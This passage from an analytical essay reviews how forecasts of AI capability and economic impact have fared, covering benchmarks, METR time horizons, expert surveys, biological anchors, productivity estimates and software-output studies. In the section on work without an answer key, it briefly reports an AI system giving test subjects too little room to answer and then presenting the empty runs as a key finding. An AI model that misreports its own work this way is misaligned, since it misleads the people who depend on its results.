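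In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single dimension, general capability, dominated the scores on 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI called the main remaining pattern "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Those models score higher in software engineering and lower in mathematics than their general capability implies, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. So developers can push a model towards some skills, but so far the differences are small compared with the general rise in capability.

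Epoch AI combines the benchmarks into one index, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale, and assumes that a model's accuracy rises roughly in line with its capability. Because the index assumes a single scale, its fit to its own benchmarks isn't extra evidence that one exists. The evidence comes from correlations between separate benchmarks. Those benchmarks test computer tasks that someone can grade, so the correlations don't show whether physical work or running a hospital would improve at the same pace.

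Grouping is therefore justified for claims about what general models can do, and it affects how their probabilities combine. Suppose someone gives five such claims a 60% chance each. If the claims were independent, there would be an 8% chance that all five come true and a 99% chance that at least one does. If they depended entirely on the same underlying progress, both figures would be 60%. Judging by the benchmark evidence, the true figures lie somewhere between these two cases.

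### A test for a grouped claim

Take the claim that AI will transform office work, medicine and transport by 2035. Four questions show what holds it together:

1. **Does the argument survive without the shared name?** Replace "AI" with the system that each part needs. If offices need a language model and lorries need a separate driving system, a setback for driverless lorries is little reason to doubt the forecast for offices.
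2. **Do the parts need the same thing?** Office work and medical paperwork may both depend on models that make fewer mistakes. Estimate the chance of that first, and then the chance of each part if it happens.
3. **Would each part pay off alone?** If a hospital gains only after it changes its records and staffing, the claim includes those changes too, and its date depends on the slowest of them.
4. **Does one part have to come before another?** Better diagnosis might lead to earlier treatment, and earlier treatment to longer lives. Multiply the probabilities along the chain, each one assuming that the previous step has happened.

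A claim can rely on several of these connections at once. If the last three questions reveal none, the parts share only a name, and each needs its own probability and reference class.

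## How forecasts of AI capability have turned out

Earlier claims about what AI will be able to do are the closest reference class for new ones, and they include large errors in both directions. Forecasts that machines would soon do whole jobs overestimated progress, while forecasts since about 2020 of how well AI would do on tests have mostly underestimated it.

### Whole jobs, forecast too early

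Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. When a computer first proved an important theorem depends on what counts as important. A program called EQP settled an open question in algebra in 1996, but AI systems only began proving results that many mathematicians had sought for decades in the 2020s. Machines still cannot do all human work, 41 years after the forecast date.

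Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Both deadlines have passed. His forecast combined a claim about how well software would read scans with a claim about the need for radiologists. Software did become good at reading scans. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen mammograms found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do. But hospitals still wanted radiologists, who also decide which scans to order, advise other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. That year Hinton told The New York Times that his remark had been too broad, and that it was wrong about the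 timing but not the direction.

Carmakers predicted when driverless cars would arrive. Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. Ford planned to have a driverless car carrying passengers in 2021, but the company developing its driving system closed in 2022. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and by 2026 was operating in several large American cities. Driverless cars therefore arrived close to some of the promised dates, but not in the promised numbers.

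In all three cases, the forecaster had seen a machine do part of a job well and expected similar results on the rest, which was harder. A car that handles 99% of trips still needs a driver, because nobody knows in advance which trips it can't handle.

### Test scores, forecast too late

The best evidence of forecasts that were too low comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

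Both groups did badly on AI, and the superforecasters did worse, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table gives the probability each group assigned to a result as good as the one AI achieved.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
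| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025, each solving five of the six problems. If each row is scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% to all four would have scored 0.25.

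The four misses share a cause, since general progress in language models raised all the scores. The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Their habit of starting from base rates probably led them to underestimate AI, because the recent past was a poor guide to it in 2022. They had a warning from forecasts of the best MATH score a year ahead, which the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021. The forecasts were about 13%, but a Google model reached 50%.

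### What AI researchers expected

Since 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues have asked AI researchers when they expect high-level machine intelligence. Grace's team defines this as the point when machines, without help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team combines the answers into one forecast.

| Survey | Researchers who answered | Date with a 50% chance |
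|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The date barely moved in six years and then jumped forward by thirteen in one, after the release of ChatGPT. Nobody can score any of the three yet. However, the 2016 survey also asked about single tasks, and some of those dates have passed or have been overtaken:

| Task | Expected in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
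| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | About 2022 | No robot did so by then |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | Chatbots could by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | About 2050 | An AI system solved all 12 problems in December 2025, some after the time limit |

The same researchers were too optimistic about when AI would do a physical chore and 25 years too pessimistic about mathematics, so shifting all their dates in one direction would have made one of these errors worse.

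AI researchers' forecasts also depended on the wording of the question. In 2023 Grace's team asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The first group's combined forecast was 2047 and the second group's was 2116. These dates ought to be close, since occupations are made of tasks, but they are 69 years apart. A median date for a bundle as large as "all human work" is therefore weak evidence, even when many experts contribute to it.

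In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy about once a month (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Most of the questions have deadlines from 2027 to 2040, so few of the forecasts can be scored yet. But repeated surveys allow a test of calibration before the outcomes are known. A well-calibrated forecaster's revisions should be about as likely to go one way as the other, so if the panel's predicted dates for AI milestones keep moving earlier, its members are updating too slowly.

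### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast transformative AI without asking anyone for a date. Her method compared the computing power that training such a system would need with the computing power that developers could afford:

1. Estimate how many calculations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower that number each year, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer calculations.
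3. Estimate how many calculations a dollar will buy each year.
4. Estimate how much a developer would spend on one training run. The forecast date is the year when the largest affordable run is big enough.

Cotra's method is named for its first step, which sets biological anchors. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a person of about thirty, who has lived roughly 10⁹ seconds, has done about 10²⁴. Cotra used this as a low anchor. The high anchor, about 10⁴¹, counts the calculations done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors during evolution. Cotra gave most weight to anchors in between, based on the size of the brain and the way neural networks learn. The resulting forecast gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2052.

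In 2026, Scott Alexander revisited the forecast on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and concluded that its estimates had held up fairly well, except the one for algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given task every two to three years. The only study of the question in 2020 was by two OpenAI researchers, who had found a halving every 16 months for image recognition, and Cotra adjusted that to a slower pace. Epoch AI later estimated a halving about every eight months for language models.

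A simplified version of the model shows how much the forecast depends on the halving time. It assumes that the number of calculations a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years and that spending doubles every two years. The table starts with a halving time that gives a forecast of 2052, then changes only the halving time.

| Time for algorithms to halve the calculations needed | Doublings a year, all three trends together | Date |
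|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 1.3 | 2052 |
| 16 months | 1.65 | 2045 |
| 8 months | 2.4 | 2037 |

These dates are only illustrations, because Cotra's full model slows down in later years, when spending reaches a ceiling. But they fit Alexander's judgement that even without rounding, the 2020 study would have given a date that was much too late. Since 2052 is far off, only the study's inputs can be checked so far.

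Some readers of the blog suspected a different cause: social pressure may have favoured a respectable mid-century date, and Cotra would have offset a higher number for algorithms by adjusting something else. They noted that Cotra moved the median to 2040 in 2022, when opinion was moving the same way, and attributed most of the change to further thought and discussion rather than events. Alexander answered that Cotra had little freedom over the estimate that caused the error, because there was only one study to use. The change also came before ChatGPT, which moved opinion most. The suspicion is hard to refute, which also makes it of little use to a forecaster.

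### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in units that are easier to picture. It first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of many tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to each model's results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. The curve can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs to complete it, and k sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length, measured in human time rather than the model's, at which the model succeeds half the time.

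GPT-5's estimated time horizon is much shorter when a higher success rate is required. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that in August 2025 METR put it at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. The 80% figure is more relevant to someone who needs reliable results.

In March 2025 the longest 50% horizon was about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the longest would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling every 3.6 months.

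In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the January forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead, while warning that the February estimate was very uncertain. METR's 27 hours falls well inside the January range. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks and the year isn't over, but so far the January forecast looks better than the March one.

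Two independent checks support the trend more than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress.

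A good fit also doesn't show how long a trend will last. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). But a commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that predicting that a trend will stop has worked less well than predicting that it will continue, although every trend stops eventually. The record of AI since 2020 supports this argument.

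### Mathematics in 2026

AI has exceeded forecasters' expectations most in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems moved from competition problems to open questions that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Few forecasters in 2022 can have expected this so soon.

In November Anthropic announced that its newest model had built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026). Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but a computer can check a proof only if every step is written in a formal language. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard began this translation in 2024, with five years of funding to cover part of the work. Translating a known proof isn't a discovery, and a program can confirm at once whether each step is right. The task is therefore ideal for AI, and the result is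 weaker evidence about jobs where answers are harder to check.

### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research. Staff graded the models by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. In the October round, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the November round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra*, none of six models reached the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are nearly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

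A score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to doing the job. Someone still has to find and fix the faults, and some are hard to notice. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they are improving at test design too. METR rated the best design "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human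 Work* (2026).

OpenAI has reported mixed evidence on its own forecast. In September it announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by that month (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It defined the term as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Both reports can be accurate, because the definition requires only that the system can do some tasks that would take a researcher days, and doesn't specify how often it must succeed. That makes the forecast easy to meet, especially since OpenAI judged the result itself.

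If models complete a little under half of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also lists objections to the comparison, including that some of the tasks employees set may be impossible, which would lower the success rate however capable the model was.

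Naam's main target was *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, and its parts have come out very differently:

| Part of the scenario | Position |
|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, by August 2025 | Too high: 85% expected, about 75% reached |
| Length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Too high by a factor of more than 100, by Naam's estimate |
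| How much AI speeds up AI research | Too low: progress at Anthropic about twice as fast, several months ahead of the scenario |

The first row comes from a commenter on tdo's page, and the last from Mowshowitz's summary of METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The last row is the hardest to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The doubling also has a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

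### Whether the questions were a fair sample

Nearly all the forecasts that came out too low were about tests with checkable answers. Researchers choose such tests because they are easy to grade, and developers can train models on similar tasks by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress on tasks whose answers are hard to verify may not have sped up as much as its measurements suggest.

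A forecast based on a benchmark of checkable tasks can overstate how much of a job AI does well. Suppose checkable tasks take up 40% of the hours in a job, and AI does 90% of them well but only 10% of the other tasks. Measured by hours, AI does 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 42%, of the job well, but it would score 90% on a benchmark made only of checkable tasks. If that score rose to 100% and AI got no better at the other tasks, the share of the job it does well would rise only to 46%.

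Even when a benchmark's tasks are chosen by economic value, a high average score can be a poor guide to the economy as a whole. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, built a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields where it expects advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and law. It deliberately left out government and real estate, as Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. This selection is sensible for comparing the best models.

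Task selection can also make AI look worse. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. Models will keep failing a test that drops the tasks they can do, however much they improve. The finding that "no model met the standard on any task" is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. The rise in the top score from 65% to 82% within a month may be more informative, if the tasks and grading stayed the same.

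The forecasts are also a selected sample. Simon's and Hinton's are famous because they failed, and the tournament's organisers asked about benchmarks that still had room for improvement in 2022. Counting past errors in each direction therefore doesn't show how likely the next forecast is to be too high or too low. A fairer test would draw tasks at random from records of an ordinary week's work, before anyone checked which ones AI could do, and would keep every task even after models learned to do it.

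## How forecasts of AI's use and economic effect are turning out

Nobody has yet drawn a random sample of ordinary work and tested AI on it. Economists who estimate AI's effect on the whole economy usually start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in about 900 occupations. They judge which tasks AI could do, estimate the savings and scale them up. Goldman Sachs and the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu both used this method, but Goldman's estimate of the annual productivity gain is more than twenty times Acemoglu's.

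### From tasks to productivity

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. Their estimate has four steps:

1. AI can do 13 of O*NET's 39 kinds of work activity, up to a middling level of difficulty. For example, it can complete a small business's tax forms but can't make a complicated court ruling. Outdoor and physical jobs don't count. This leaves about a quarter of American work.
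2. In jobs where AI could do at least half the tasks, it replaces the workers, who make up 7% of the total. Most of them find new jobs that are slightly less productive.
3. Another 63% of workers keep their jobs and become more productive, at rates that Goldman took from five studies of firms using earlier kinds of AI. The median gain was 2.6 percentage points a year.
4. The gains arrive over ten years, starting when about half of businesses have adopted the technology.

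Hatzius and colleagues estimated that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, doubling the recent rate and leaving output per hour about 16% higher after ten years. Their estimates ranged from 0.3 to about 3 points when they varied the difficulty of the tasks, the number of jobs lost and the speed of adoption. They thought the uncertainty too great to include the 1.5-point estimate in Goldman Sachs' economic forecasts. A later Goldman Sachs forecast, in *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, was much lower, at 0.4 points of extra US GDP growth by 2034.

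Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied four numbers:

gain = 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.66%

The framework multiplies four numbers to estimate the rise over ten years in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. They are the share of work that AI could do, the fraction of that work that companies would find worth automating within ten years, the labour cost saved on those tasks, and labour's share of their total cost. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) used the same framework with a wider measure of the work AI could do and estimated a rise of 1.5% by 2035.

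| Estimate | What it measures | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US labour productivity, for ten years after half of businesses adopt | 1.5 points |
| McKinsey, 2023 | Labour productivity, to 2040 | 0.1–0.6 points |
| Goldman Sachs, later forecast | US GDP, by 2034 | 0.4 points |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | US total factor productivity, over ten years | 0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | US productivity and GDP, to 2035 | 0.15 points |

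The measures differ in that labour productivity also rises when companies buy more equipment, but this explains little of the gap. Acemoglu expected GDP to rise by only about 1% over the ten years, even with the extra investment that AI would prompt.

### Which inputs cause the gap

Changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the inputs | Gain over ten years |
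|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Every task AI could do is worth automating | 2.9% |
| Also, AI could do a quarter of all work, as Goldman assumed | 3.6% |
| Also, AI saves twice as much labour on each task | 7.2% |

Acemoglu's forecast depends most on his assumption that 23% of the tasks AI could do are worth automating. He took that figure from a study of computer vision, where a company often has to pay for its own system before it saves anything. A company that rents a general model avoids most of that cost, so 23% is probably too low for today's AI.

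Even the last row is less than half of Goldman's 16%. The rest comes from Goldman's third step. If AI replaced no workers, Goldman's estimate would fall only from 1.5 points to 1.2, so most of it depends on the growth rates of firms that adopted AI early. The figures in the five studies ranged from 1.7 to 6.8 points a year. Firms that adopt a technology early may also already be growing faster than others.

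Newer evidence suggests this input was too high. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but 89%, including about five in six of those using AI, had seen no effect on sales per employee over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly half a point a year, which is closer to Goldman's later forecast than to its first estimate or to Acemoglu's. Anyone can check this forecast by repeating the survey in about two years.

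Forecasts also depend on judgements about which tasks AI can do. Goldman estimated that AI could do at least half of the work in 7% of employment, while the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated that it could do so in 42% of jobs. Goldman counted only tasks up to a level of difficulty that AI models have since passed.

### McKinsey's method, used again

Michael Chui, who led McKinsey's rescoring of its Internet of Things forecast, was also the first author of its 2023 report *The economic potential of generative AI*. The report lists 63 uses in 16 business functions, such as customer service and software engineering, and puts their combined potential value at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. For each use, McKinsey estimated how much of the function's cost AI could save, and in customer service it expected productivity gains worth 30 to 45% of current costs.

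McKinsey's headline total for generative AI uses the scale and impact factors from its earlier method but leaves out the third, adoption. The Internet of Things estimate included a guess at how many users there would be by 2025, and that guess accounted for three-quarters of the later cut at the top of the range. The generative AI total has no date or adoption rate, so slow adoption can't prove it wrong. Adoption appears only in McKinsey's separate estimate of productivity growth, and is a main reason that range is so wide, from 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year.

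The new total has some of the same weaknesses as the earlier one, such as overlapping uses and the lack of a probability. It also counts the saved hours as valuable whether or not companies find other work for the staff.

The slow adoption may not carry over fully to generative AI. An office worker can start using a chatbot the same day, much like a robot vacuum cleaner, but handing a whole company process to AI is more like adopting factory sensors.

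### How many businesses use AI

The share of businesses using AI depends on who counts and how:

| Source | What counts as use | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Producing goods or services, in the last two weeks | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| US Census Bureau | The same | Late 2025 | About 10% |
| US Census Bureau | Any business function, in the last two weeks | November 2025 | 17.3% |
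| US Census Bureau | The same | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| St. Louis Fed | Paying for an AI product or service | September 2026 | More than half |
| Yotzov and colleagues | The executive says the firm uses AI | Winter 2025–26 | 69% |

The first two rows come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and the next two from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The percentage jumps between the second and third rows because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. The figure in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) comes from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, so it describes Ramp's customers, who may be quicker than most to buy software. The Census survey covers far more businesses, most of them small. By October 2026, 41% of surveyed businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21% of those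 with five to nine, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

Goldman estimates that ten years of gains will begin once about half of businesses have adopted AI. By Ramp's count, that has already happened. By the Census count, it would happen in late 2029 if adoption kept rising at the past year's pace, and sooner if adoption sped up. Two people who accept Goldman's estimate could therefore disagree by three years about when to expect the gains, depending on which count they use.

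The Census figures have already misled readers once. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing AI use at large companies falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. By February 2026, under the broader question, about 30% of large companies reported using AI, and by October 41% did. The two series can't be joined because the question changed, but the steady rise since February is hard to reconcile with a lasting decline. Since 19 October, because of an executive order, the survey has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. The new wording may cause another break in the series.

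Adoption figures also overstate how much people and firms use AI. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Oxford Economics' *US AI tracker* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of adopting firms use AI for only a few functions.

### What productivity and profits can show

US productivity has grown faster since 2019 than it did in the 2010s. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to causes other than AI, including tighter immigration policy and a sharp drop in temporary jobs. Both removed many workers from low-productivity work, which raises average productivity without making anyone more productive.

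A rough calculation shows how small AI's contribution could be so far. The same article cites an estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025. Suppose that they used it for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, like the executives, and got 30% more done in those hours:

0.41 × (1.5 / 40) × 0.30 ≈ 0.5%

Spread over three years, that is less than 0.2 points a year, too little to detect in figures that the government revises by larger amounts. Productivity statistics from those years are therefore poor evidence for or against Goldman's estimate, whose gains would come later.

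In March 2026 Goldman Sachs found no meaningful effect of AI on productivity across the economy, but a median gain of about 30% among companies that had measured specific tasks, mostly in customer support and software development. Only 10% of large listed companies had quantified AI's effect in any specific use, and 1% its effect on earnings, according to Fortune (2026). Companies whose trials went badly had less reason to publish a number, so 30% is probably too high for companies that didn't report one.

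*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, became famous for the claim that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey answers from senior leaders and a review of some 300 public projects. For custom-built tools, 60% of organisations had considered one, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had reached full use. The 5% is a share of all organisations, including those that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, about a quarter went on to full use. The sample was small, and many of the pilots were only months old.

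Profits show a similar pattern to the surveys. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, wrote in October 2026 that AI had brought no financial payoff to American companies outside technology (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). Revenue per worker and profit margins were rising at the seven largest technology companies and flat across the rest of the S&P 500. This is good evidence that AI has not yet made most companies richer, but weaker evidence that AI is not useful, because when companies all cut their costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on as lower prices.

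Customers are paying for AI. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That annualised figure is over three times what GE once hoped to earn from software in 2020, but only about 0.04% of world output.

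Even revenue figures depend on how sales are counted. In September, reporters widely put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explained that this number had been adjusted upwards to count sales through partners in full.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Tabarrok reports that almost 96% of businesses told the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had not changed their total employment, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman has since found slower employment growth in US service industries where more firms use AI. The slower growth may have other causes, but these industries are worth watching because a firm can report no change while hiring fewer people than it otherwise would.

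### Twice as many pull requests

AI has gone furthest in software, so software offers the best early view of what heavy use does. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues check before adding them to the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

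The company reached its target in the tenth month:

| Measure | Before the announcement | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a month per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests on which a person wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

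Only part of the doubling is clearly due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising as they used AI more, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026. It may have come from better models or automated review, or from something unrelated to AI, so AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.1 times the earlier level.

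Even the lower figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adoption of 14% and 18%, though the 18% gain could be due to chance. Output roughly tripled among the quarter of developers who used AI the most and did not rise among light users, but this may be because productive developers use more AI.

The developers don't seem to have gamed the target, since their pieces of work got bigger rather than being split into smaller ones. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though this measure misses problems that build slowly, such as code that nobody understands.

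The load on reviewers doubled. The company kept up by handing much of the checking to AI, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Monthly spending per developer on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The company had no limits on AI spending and plenty of new code. The gain was 44% in newer code, compared with 12%, which could be due to chance, in code started before 2022. He and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

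### From code to finished software

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the later steps in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Commits, which are saved batches of changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with the first two generations and 180% with all three.

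The gains shrink at each step towards a finished product:

| Output | Level with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this by weak links. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and launch the product, and faster coding doesn't speed those steps up. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. For a single step with equal weights, that implies:

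output = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here C is the amount of incoming code and H is the human effort spent on it, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because H stays at 1.

Demirer and colleagues also studied four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen broadly since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and more of the new ones have almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves, which may provide much of the benefit.

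The software company that He and colleagues studied doubled its pull requests, but the study had no figures for its releases or sales. Among the developers that Demirer and colleagues studied, pull requests reached 2.5 times their level without the tools, while releases reached only 1.3 times. A claim that AI "doubled output" could therefore be true of one step in software development but greatly overstate the gain for the business.

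### Why the gains might be slow

One explanation is the productivity J-curve, described in *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021). A company that adopts a major technology also has to retrain people and reorganise work. Statisticians count the staff time as an input but don't count the reorganised company as output, so measured productivity first falls below its true level and later rises above it. Suppose a firm takes 5 of its 100 employees off their usual jobs for two years to rebuild its billing. Its sales per employee fall by 5%, although it is building something valuable. When billing improves, its measured productivity jumps, with no recorded investment to explain the rise.

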